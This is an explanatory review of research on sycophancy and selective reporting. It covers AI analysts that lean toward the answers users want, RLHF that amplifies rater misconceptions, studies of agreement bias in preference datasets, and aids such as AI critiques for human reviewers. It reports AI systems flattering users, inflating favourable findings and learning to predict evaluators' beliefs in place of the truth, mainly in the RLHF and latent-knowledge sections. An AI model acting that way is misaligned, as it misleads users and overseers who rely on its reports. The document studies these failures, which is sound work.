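The weakness is hard to fix because a request with acceptable wording is often legitimate. Bertran and colleagues recommend running many defensible analyses and publishing the full spread of results to show how uncertain a finding is. An honest analyst and a p-hacker may therefore ask for the same set of analyses. They differ in whether they report all the results or only the largest, and they may not decide that until after the model has finished. A model that judges requests by their wording will sometimes refuse the honest analyst and help the p-hacker.

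### Write-ups that depart from the numbers

Balani and Panda also ran their own experiment, which tested only the write-up because the model had no analysis to choose. They gave a model one of four fixed summaries of results and asked for a report. One summary showed a real effect, and another showed an apparent effect that disappeared after a further check. The other two showed no significant effect, one from a large enough study and one from a study too small to be conclusive. Each request was either neutral or asked for honesty, harsh criticism, or the strongest possible positive case. They collected 30 reports for each combination, 480 in all, and a second AI model compared each report with the correct interpretation.

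AI analysts pressed for a positive case almost never made false claims to support it. The judging model found only 5 reports in the whole set that presented results more favourably than the data supported. For the large study with no effect, asking for a positive case changed the tone of 90% of reports but led to no factual errors.

The errors went in other directions. When the model received a real effect and a request for harsh criticism, 29 of 30 reports cast unjustified doubt on the effect, for example by pointing to the sample size or calling the results suspiciously uniform. When it received the small study and a request for a positive case, all 30 reports misdescribed the result. Most of these said the study had shown there was no effect, when it was too small to tell, so the error went against what the user wanted.

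These figures are less reliable than they look because the judging model's labels were inconsistent. It was supposed to label a report as a change of tone only if the report's conclusion was essentially correct, but it gave that label to all 29 reports it had also classified as wrongly casting doubt on the real effect. Some of those reports may have been one-sided, which the request for harsh criticism called for, rather than false.

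Even so, this contrasts sharply with Claude Code's 18 supportive verdicts out of 20. Claude Code had dozens of estimates, several of which usually pointed in the direction the user wanted, whereas Balani and Panda's model had a single set of numbers and a summary that made clear whether the effect had survived further checks. It may be much easier for a model to give users the answer they want when it can cite something true in support. That would also fit Asher and colleagues' finding that agents inflated a study's results more when it left more choices open.

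The experiment on harsh criticism is also relevant to reviewers who dislike a result. A manager who asks an AI system to find everything wrong with an unwelcome analysis will probably get a persuasive list, even if the analysis is sound. The list is weak evidence of a problem unless the manager makes the same request about results they like.

### What a reader of the final report can detect

The people who rely on an analysis usually see only the version someone chose to report. Miao and colleagues tested whether reviewers could spot a problem from that version alone. They gave reviewers a summary of each reported analysis, with about as much detail as a published paper, and asked whether it contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 analyses. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields reviewed 40 of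 them, with three reviewers per analysis, and 31 were approved by a majority of their reviewers.

Analyses from agents with opposing beliefs passed the AI review at similar rates, so the review did not favour one side. It also could not reveal that either side had been selective, because the reviewers judged the quality of one analysis and knew nothing about the 99 models the agent had set aside. The human reviewers agreed with one another only weakly, which suggests that even judging one analysis was difficult.

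Bertran and colleagues gave their AI auditor the full transcript of every run, including the intermediate results. It rejected 53 to 57% of the runs whose prompts had asked for confirmation, compared with 21 to 23% of the others, often because the agent had searched through many analyses or overstated its findings. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the differences in results between prompts but did not remove them. Some of the remaining analyses were acceptable individually but leaned towards the requested answer as a group.

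A reader can better judge a result by asking how unusual it is among all the analyses someone might reasonably have run. Miao and colleagues propose a measure of this, the m-value. They collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that had passed review, from agents with opposing beliefs and from neutral ones. The m-value of a reported result is twice the share of these analyses whose results lie at least as far out on the same side of the distribution. Unlike a p-value, which measures how often chance would produce such a result with one fixed analysis, the m-value measures how often other analyses of the same data would produce it.

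Of the human teams' results, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the roughly 5% expected if the teams had reported typical analyses. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of substantial selective reporting.

People may also analyse data differently from AI agents. About a fifth of the human analyses used methods that did not appear in the agents' collection, and an expert's unusual choice can be the best one. A low m-value is therefore a reason to ask how someone arrived at a result, not proof that they p-hacked. The collection cost only about $100 and can be reused to check any later claim about the same question and data.

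## How the beliefs of raters and developers enter a trained model

When a rater chooses between two AI responses, a developer may record the choice as preference data and train a model on it. Unlike a selectively reported analysis, which misleads only the people who rely on it, the choice can then affect the model's answers to people who know nothing about the choice or the rater.

### From a rater's choice to a model's answer

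Suppose a developer is training a model, and 60% of the raters wrongly believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. The raters compare two equally well-written answers to the question of whether it is, a "yes" and a "no", and each picks the one that matches their own belief. They therefore prefer the wrong answer by 60% to 40%.

Hiring more raters would not fix this. Errors that vary randomly around the right answer average out as a dataset grows, but errors in a shared direction remain. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), which proposes a hypothesis without testing it, makes this argument about raters whose judgment shifts under stressful working conditions. The reasoning applies equally well to a popular misconception. With a thousand raters instead of ten, the developer would measure the 60% more precisely without getting any closer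 to the truth.

The reward model turns these choices into scores. Developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards, *r*(A) and *r*(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp[*r*(B) − *r*(A)])

A 60% preference for "yes" gives that answer a reward about 0.405 higher than "no", which is the natural logarithm of 0.6 ÷ 0.4.

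RLHF then trains the model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Without the penalty, training could push the model towards any response the reward model happened to overrate. A number called β sets how strong the penalty is. The best trade-off between reward and penalty is a model that gives each answer with a probability proportional to:

old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

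Suppose the original model wrongly answers "yes" 20% of the time and β is 0.1. The reward difference divided by β is 4.05, so training multiplies the odds of "yes" by exp(4.05), or about 58. The odds go from 4 to 1 against to about 14 to 1 in favour. A modest majority of mistaken raters has therefore raised the model's error rate from 20% to about 94%.

The table shows how often the trained model answers "yes" for other values, always starting from 20%.

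| Raters who prefer "yes" | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 51% | 21% | 23% | 27% |
| 55% | 23% | 41% | 65% |
| 60% | 27% | 65% | 94% |

The top row shows that if only 40% of raters held the misconception, training would nearly eliminate the wrong answer. RLHF with a weak penalty makes the model give the majority's answer almost every time, which is useful when the majority is right.

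### When training increases agreement

The user in the Great Wall example had no view, but Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study prompts in which the user conveys a false belief, and work out when training makes a model more likely to endorse it. They sort the original model's possible responses into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it, and average exp(reward ÷ β) over each group. Training increases sycophancy on that prompt exactly when the average is higher for the endorsing responses. (Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here, so a larger value means harder training.) When training is very gentle, comparing the two groups' average rewards is enough.

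The exponential gives most of the weight to the few responses with the highest scores. Suppose the original model corrects the user 80% of the time, agrees tactfully 10% of the time and gushes with agreement 10% of the time. Raters prefer the tactful agreement to the correction 60% of the time, but prefer the gushing version only 25% of the time, so overall they favour the correction. With β at 1, training lowers the total rate of agreement from 20% to 19%. With β at 0.1, it raises the rate to 88%, nearly all of it tactful. Training with a low β can therefore produce a sycophantic model even from raters who usually reject sycophancy, as long as they prefer its most polished form to a correction.

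The effect also depends on the original model. Training multiplies the odds of an answer, so it cannot make an answer more common if the model never gives it. If the original model in the Great Wall example had answered "yes" 1% of the time instead of 20%, the trained model would do so 37% of the time instead of 94%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect almost vanishes when a model gives the factual answer with high confidence, whatever the user thinks.

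They also measured how often real reward models meet the condition for gentle training. They took questions with known answers and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The correcting responses scored higher on the rest, which would be surprising if raters simply liked being agreed with.

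Researchers had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. On prompts where the reward favoured agreement, sycophancy rose as the number of responses increased, and on the others it fell. The model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

Keeping the highest-scoring of several responses resembles the furniture manager's retries, with the reward model as the reviewer. This method uses only the ranking of the responses, so how strongly the raters favored one answer no longer matters. If "yes" scores even slightly higher than "no" and the original model answers "yes" 20% of the time, the best of ten responses will be "yes" 89% of the time, whether 51% or 99% of raters preferred "yes".

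All these calculations describe ideal training. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and that real training only approximates the best trade-off, so the results could differ in either direction.

### A penalty for endorsing false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of any response that endorses a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making such responses more common. If a user had stated the Great Wall misconception, with the same figures as before, the penalty would be 0.405. This would exactly cancel the raters' lean, and the model would agree 20% of the time, as it did originally. They prove that, among all models no more sycophantic than the original, the corrected one is closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced.

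The proof does not show that the correction works in practice, and Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with it. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who found that subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy when they used the reward to choose the best of several responses. A developer would need a program that reliably detects agreement, including agreement conveyed by omission. Training might also teach the model to exploit that program's mistakes.

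To penalize responses that agree with a user's false beliefs, the developer must know which beliefs are false. The developer can easily check a claim about the Great Wall, but can't know next year's demand for office chairs. If the people who label the beliefs share a misconception, they will mark a user's correct belief as false, and training will penalize responses that rightly agree with it.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

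In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the first major evidence that preference data favour sycophancy. They tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all were sycophantic. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when users suggested a wrong answer, even if they said they were really not sure of it. When users challenged its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

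Developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in that feedback. They used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. They fitted a statistical model that predicted the raters' choices from these features. No single feature changed the chance that raters preferred a response by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. Being truthful also made raters more likely to prefer a response.

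It was less clear whether this preference made the trained models more sycophantic. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the chosen responses were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback to what users said they liked. The model was already sycophantic before that stage, so earlier training must have contributed too.

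These results did not show how much of the agreement was warranted. Raters should prefer a response that agrees with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta therefore had an AI grader judge both how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They graded 41,783 instances from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (votes from people comparing models on a public website) and Community Alignment (choices by annotators in five countries).

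The table gives two gaps for each dataset. The agreement gap is how much more often the more agreeable response was preferred than the less agreeable one. The inappropriate-agreement gap is the same comparison for responses that failed to challenge a claim when they should have. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts and covers only pairs in which the grader flagged exactly one response for inappropriate agreement.

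| Dataset | Agreement gap (percentage points) | Inappropriate-agreement gap (percentage points) | How often raters chose the flagged response |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.6 | 2.3 | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | 8.6 | 2.0 | 55% |
| Community Alignment | 1.5 | 0.1 | 50% |

Much of the preference for agreement was harmless. When users made correct factual claims, the agreement gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. Raters also tended to reject responses that disputed a correct claim. The datasets diverged when users were wrong. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter people.

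### Can a small lean still matter?

The inappropriate-agreement gaps are small partly because the two responses seldom differed in this respect. In about 85% of the HH-RLHF comparisons, the grader flagged both responses or neither. When it flagged only one, the raters picked that response 58% of the time, close to the 60% in the Great Wall example.

If these shares were the raters' preferences on a single question, then under the formula, training could turn a lean that seems trivial as an average into a large one. With β at 0.1 and a model that starts out agreeing inappropriately 20% of the time, training on HH-RLHF's preference would raise the rate to about 86%, Chatbot Arena's to roughly two-thirds, and Community Alignment's to only 23%.

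These figures are not reliable forecasts. The flagged responses may have won because they were clearer or more detailed, and a reward model could learn to reward those qualities instead of agreement. The figures also average over prompts where raters strongly favour agreement and prompts where they reject it, whereas training acts on each prompt separately. The grading is also uncertain. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated it with other AI graders, pairs of graders agreed on only 71 to 78% of the flags for inappropriate agreement. If the grading errors are random, they would make the raters' lean look smaller than it is.

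Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a reward model may learn a general link between agreement and reward even from a dataset full of correct claims, where agreement is rewarded for good reasons. A model that learned this link would also apply it to users who are wrong. The researchers didn't train any models on the three datasets, so they could not measure how often this happens.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that had become sycophantic, which is at least one sign that the risk is real. Shapira and colleagues cite company reports that attribute the problem to giving short-term preference signals too much weight in training. They trace sycophancy to the preference data but think removing human bias from it is often infeasible, so they correct the reward instead. Bhattacharjee and colleagues would change the data by recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing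 the comparisons so that training does not reward agreement where users need correcting.

### Whose belief do the ratings reflect?

A rater can favour a response because it matches the rater's own belief, as in the Great Wall example, or because it matches the user's. Sharma et al. and Bhattacharjee et al. both compared responses with what the user had said in the prompt, not with the raters' own beliefs. Their results are direct evidence about sycophancy, but only indirect evidence about whether raters favour responses that agree with them.

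How close the two beliefs are depends on who did the rating:

- On Chatbot Arena, the voters are real users of the site, so the view in the prompt is generally the rater's own.
- For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the requests. They were playing the part of the user and may or may not have shared the user's view.
- For Community Alignment, the developers recruited annotators in several countries to capture a range of values. The gap measures agreement with the view in the prompt, whatever the annotator thought.

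Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because they share the user's misconception, or because agreeing seems kinder even when they don't. They conjecture that if shared misconceptions matter much, the bias should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the responses. The larger gaps in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena loosely fit this conjecture, but the three datasets also differ in their instructions, topics and choice of raters.

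Sharma and colleagues came closer to separating the two in another experiment. For each of 266 misconceptions, they paired a response that endorsed it with one that corrected it and explained why. Five crowdworkers judged each pair. None of them was the user who held the misconception, and none could look anything up. They generally preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder to recognise.

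These raters had no belief to defend in the conversation, so flattery cannot easily explain their mistakes. Some may have shared the misconception, and others may have found the false response convincing. The researchers had made it as persuasive as they could by choosing the best of 4,096 attempts. Recording each rater's beliefs beforehand would have shown which explanation was right.

On the same misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model scored the sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time. A correction may therefore survive training only if it includes an explanation.

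People have the most reason to favour agreement when a question concerns their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two preregistered experiments on disputes with others, involving 1,604 people. In one, participants talked to an AI model about a real conflict from their past. Sycophantic responses made people more convinced that they were in the right, less willing to repair the relationship, and more trusting of the model. A developer who trains on such users' ratings would probably reward sycophantic responses even though they serve users worse.

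Having one person write the prompt and another rate the responses should help with this, because the rater would have no stake in the dispute. It would not help in the Great Wall example, where the rater's mistake is unrelated to the user.

### Paying people to agree with the boss

Economists described a similar problem in companies long before RLHF. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that workers have a reason to conform to a supervisor's opinion when their pay depends on the supervisor's subjective judgment. The blog post *Why Yes Men* explains Prendergast's model.

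Suppose the furniture manager asks an analyst to estimate next year's growth in chair sales. More research makes the estimate more accurate, but nobody else will learn the true figure, so the manager cannot reward accuracy directly. Instead, the manager pays a bonus that grows as the analyst's figure gets closer to the manager's own rough estimate.

This works if the analyst doesn't know what the manager thinks. The manager's estimate is a noisy version of the truth, so the analyst's best chance of coming close to it is to find the truth. But if the analyst learns that the manager expects 5% growth, reporting 5% earns the full bonus with no research. If research pointed to zero growth, reporting that would cost the analyst money. The analyst therefore earns more by finding out the manager's opinion than by studying the market.

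Prendergast suggests that a company may do better to give up performance pay altogether, because workers whose pay doesn't depend on the supervisor's opinion have less reason to shade their reports. They also have less reason to work hard, though. A larger β involves a similar trade-off. With β at 1, the mistaken raters in the Great Wall example raise the rate of wrong answers from 20% to only 27%, instead of 94%. But on a question where the same majority is right and the original model answers correctly 20% of the time, training with this β also raises the rate of correct answers to only 27%.

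*Why Yes Men* objects that the theory doesn't fit how real bosses behave. If they wanted honest reports, they would hide their opinions until the last moment, yet most make them clear. The post suggests that managers gain from having yes-men because their own superiors judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. This would explain the furniture manager's case rather well, since a forecast of recovery looks more credible to the board when the AI assessment supports it.

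People who state a view to a chatbot and then rate its response hint at the answer they may prefer, like a boss who announces an opinion first. When raters judge a response to somebody else's neutral question, the prompt contains no such hint, but the model can still learn what raters tend to believe from the thousands of examples in training of what they reward.

### Models that learn what evaluators believe

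Researchers study this possibility as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report information it has about things its developers cannot check. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) follows a 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues in describing two ways a model might answer. A "direct translator" reports what the model represents as true. A "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence they have.

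Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback on a model's answers cannot guarantee honest answers. In one of their examples, a model answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers have the same measurements but no record of whether the sun was shining, so they can't directly check its answers about sunshine.

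Suppose evaluators make no mistakes during training. An honest model that has accurate information and a model that predicts the evaluators' verdicts will then give the same correct answers and receive identical feedback, so the feedback can't favour the honest model. Their answers differ only after training, on questions where the evaluators would be wrong. The theorem shows that a developer who relies only on feedback about behaviour can't be certain of having avoided a dishonest model, though it doesn't show that such models are likely.

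When raters are wrong about some questions, training favours a model that predicts their beliefs over one that always gives the true answer. Suppose raters judge 100 answers and are wrong about 20 of the questions. They will approve 80 of the truthful model's answers and all 100 of the other model's. The extra reward comes entirely from the questions the raters get wrong. A model could represent the Great Wall as invisible from space and still earn more reward by telling raters who believe otherwise that it is visible.

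The theorem does not rule out methods that examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites studies in which researchers used this activity to predict whether a statement was true, even when the model's text was misleading. The paper proposes training a model under evaluators of varying reliability and telling it how reliable each one is. Developers would then ask the trained model for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. This depends on the model generalizing correctly to an evaluator better than any in its training, which is difficult to check for the same reason that the original problem is.

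### Rewriting the rubric until the answers suit

Developers can also train a model on scores from an AI judge that follows written instructions (a rubric). Shapira and colleagues see their results as supporting such methods, because explicit rules need not inherit the biases of human raters. But someone has to write or approve the rules, and that person's beliefs then replace those of many raters.

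Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how well-meant rubrics can lead a judge to favour sycophancy. From a list of about 3,600 values that AI systems express in real conversations, they picked 20 that seemed likely to have this effect, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They had an AI model write a rubric for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rubrics rewarded sycophancy almost openly. For example, the one for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

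For each of 20 values, researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test responses when the rubric emphasised the value, 36.9% when it emphasised the opposite, and 37.9% when it was neutral. For all 20 values, the model trained with the rubric emphasising the value was more sycophantic than the one trained with its opposite. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at six percentage points. The average gap was still growing, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and almost 3 after 1,000.

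Three points is much less than the jump from 20% to 94% in the Great Wall example. The judge scored many things besides agreement, and training was fairly short. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also chose the values to produce an effect, so a typical rubric probably does less harm. When they picked 20 values at random instead, the differences went in both directions.

That last result matters when a developer keeps rewriting the rubric and retraining the model until its answers look right. The developer is then selecting among whole models, as a reviewer selects among individual outputs. Since harmless-sounding rubrics can shift answers either way, a developer who tries several will have some that lean towards their own view. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used fixed rubrics, so the size of this effect is unknown.

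A system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation, is much quicker to revise because the change needs no training. Small changes to the prompt can have a larger effect than the rubrics did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models system prompts with a one-paragraph profile that only described a person and didn't ask for agreement. When the profile matched the user, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

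Added text can also reduce sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before the conversations that the Claude 2 reward model scored, the responses it selected were less sycophantic. A developer can therefore easily correct excessive agreement, but can just as easily remove unwelcome answers. The two kinds of edit may look alike to outsiders. Telling them apart would require knowing which answers prompted each change and whether the developer had checked that those answers were wrong.

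## Critiques, counter-arguments and guided research as aids to the reviewer

Checking whether an unwelcome answer is wrong takes time, and often knowledge the reviewer lacks. An AI system can help by listing flaws in the output, arguing for each possible answer, or suggesting what to look up. Experiments have found some benefit from these aids, mainly for people who would otherwise trust the AI too much. There is much less evidence about reviewers who hold a firm view of their own.

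### Considering the opposite

The idea is older than AI. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that several biases come from a failure to think of possibilities that contradict a current belief. They ran two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. They either told participants to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. This reduced bias more than asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

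Asking reviewers to be fair may achieve little because most people think they already are, whereas considering the opposite is a specific task. For example, if the furniture manager rejects the forecast of flat demand because it rests on only three years of sales, the manager could ask whether three years would have seemed too few if the forecast had been for a recovery.

The method also works on experts. In *Overcoming the inevitable anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that experts who listed arguments against a suggested number were less influenced by it when making their own estimates. The experts had to think of the arguments themselves, but an AI system can supply them in seconds.

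### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues tested an AI version of this with 192 people. Each person answered four questions with two possible answers each, one question each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was, then questioned GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, and gave new estimates. They knew the model was usually but not always right. It had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants also read an argument from the model for each answer before the conversation.

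Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to the model. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Participants who read both arguments finished at 73% and the others at 69%, but reading the arguments did not significantly increase how much people improved.

The arguments made people clearly more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, and Recchia and colleagues found no corresponding loss on the questions it got right. If the arguments made no difference when the model was right, the overall four-point gap would come from a gap of about 16 points on the quarter of questions it got wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so another experiment should confirm it.

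The benefit probably came from people trusting the model less. Going by the average shift, someone who began at 50% would have ended up about 83% sure of the model's answer without the arguments and 74% sure with them. But the model was right on three questions out of four, so people who read the arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall, by a standard measure.

Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly, fewer than the 96 or so expected from tossing a coin. In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

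### Research that raises confidence in wrong answers

In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and internet access. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, on similar subjects, over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read an answer from GPT-4 that was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. For example, one question asked which of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. The list began with the two words that differed between the translations, which mean "cry" and "scream".

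The guidance did not help. People who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answer even when that answer was wrong. A bonus of $15 for each correct answer, offered to the last 39 participants, did not prevent this.

The guidance also failed to make people more sceptical when the model was wrong. Participants who had it moved just as far towards the model's wrong answers as those who did not, and less far towards its right ones. The suggestions themselves were part of the problem, since experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to help a non-expert. Following them may also have taken time from better lines of research.

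Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias. In their view, participants may have become surer of the final answer whenever they found support for any of its claims, even though a wrong answer can contain many true statements. Another possible explanation is that online sources are misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. In that case, an unbiased researcher might drift towards the same wrong answers.

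Testing people who research the questions without seeing the model's answer could help separate these explanations. Recchia and colleagues recruited ten such people, who were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen the model's answers, but two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show whether seeing the model's answers made the other participants less accurate.

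### Trust in the model is different from a view on the question

Participants in these experiments had little reason to favour either answer about Lojban or surgery. The prior belief that mattered was that the model was usually right, as the researchers had correctly told them. Their mistakes therefore resemble automation bias, although trusting the model can also make people notice whatever supports its answer, as in confirmation bias.

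The furniture manager has the opposite problem. They expect a recovery and reject the AI's forecast when it disagrees. Advice that lowers trust in the AI helps people who defer too much, but could make the manager even quicker to reject a sound forecast. A list of flaws in the output has the same drawback. Arguments for both answers are safer, because one of them always challenges the reviewer's view.

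The difference also matters for the more hopeful 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. Some of the gain there seems to have come from people using their own knowledge when they had it and deferring to the model when they didn't. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the experiment, they found that, on factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People who restarted the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right.

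People probably ask more about questions they find hard, so none of this proves that questioning the model did harm. On reading comprehension questions, the number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy, although people with a model had done better there too. Deferring to the model when unsure may explain part of the original success, but not all of it.

### Evidence without a verdict

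An AI system can also present evidence and leave the conclusion to the reviewer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance for people checking whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the AI assistant had low confidence in its verdict. On these, the assistant was right about 60% of the time, and people working alone were right 69%.

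Showing people search results and selected quotations, but not the assistant's own verdict, raised their accuracy to 73%. Accuracy rose from 71% to 79% when the verdict was right, and was 64% when it was wrong, slightly above the 62% people scored alone.

Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 84–86% when the assistant was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Overall, the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. The researchers had warned participants that the assistant could be mistaken, but the warning evidently didn't prevent the loss.

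In another condition, participants saw two complete cases, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one arguing that it was not. This neither helped when the assistant was right nor hurt when it was wrong. That seems to conflict with Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, where opposing arguments helped on questions the model got wrong, but the two experiments used different comparison groups. Recchia and colleagues' comparison group was also talking to the model and tended to defer to it, while Jain and colleagues' had no AI assistant and so had no excessive trust to correct. In both experiments, opposing arguments seem to have reduced deference without making people better at finding the truth.

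Even the best form of help, quotations and search results, no longer made a significant difference once people had gained experience. In a later round, unassisted raters' average accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. Showing people the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were alone. An organisation that tests an aid on new reviewers may therefore need to test it again a few months later.

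These raters probably had no stake in whether a sentence was accurate. A reviewer who does have a stake could pick the quotations they like from search results, so the benefit may not carry over.

### How often AI critics object to something that is right

Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that AI critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues found the same for computer code in 2024. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that these critics sometimes invented problems. They also cite Saunders and colleagues' finding that larger models are better critics but produce work that is harder to criticise.

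More recent tests suggest that people still benefit from this kind of help. *ExCritique* (2026) reports a controlled study in which participants found more flawed AI-written explanations with an interactive tool for criticising them than with a simpler tool.

The best evidence on false objections comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). They asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' referees and from three AI systems that could read each paper's files and search the web. The scientists judged 82 to 86% of the AI criticisms correct, depending on the model, compared with 92% of those from each paper's best-rated human referee and 79% of those from the worst-rated.

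Between 14 and 18% of the AI objections were wrong or unclear. The AI critics' correct objections were more often important than those of the best human referees, and about a quarter of all AI objections raised points that no human had made. But experts can find it hard to tell which objections are wrong. In 14% of cases, two scientists who rated the same criticism disagreed about whether it was correct, which is about as often as the AI critics were wrong.

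Other studies plant errors in papers to measure what critics miss. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The best system on astrophysics caught 71% of the errors in those papers. Given the same one-sentence request to write a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 61% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on copies without planted errors, and false positives came mainly from objections to the mathematics.

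Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and together they all caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. This is a serious gap for a reviewer, because a one-sided report may mislead by omission without stating anything false.

Reviewers also cannot rely on a critic to rate the severity of its own objections. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), where one model reviewed another's work, the critic labelled 70% of its correct objections as major or critical, but also 55% of its false ones. Some of the false objections, such as claims that a real software tool did not exist, came from gaps in the critic's knowledge. The study also counted objections as false if they identified real defects that predated the test, so the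 true difference between the two percentages may be larger.

### Choosing which critiques to believe

The main objection to all these aids is that reviewers can accept the critiques that match their beliefs and dismiss the rest, as they do with outputs. Suppose a critic objects to 70% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, figures loosely based on the better systems above. The table adds this critic to the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no questions, in which the manager and the AI are each right 80% of the time.

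| | Manager agrees with the output | Manager disagrees with the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output right, critic objects** | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| **Output right, no objection** | 57.6 | 14.4 |
| **Output wrong, critic objects** | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| **Output wrong, no objection** | 1.2 | 4.8 |

About 70% of objections are false when the manager agrees with the output (6.4 of 9.2), compared with 12.5% when the manager disagrees (1.6 of 12.8). The manager is therefore partly justified in being more sceptical of objections to outputs they agree with. These objections are still worth checking, because an objection raises the chance that such an output is wrong from about 6% to 30%.

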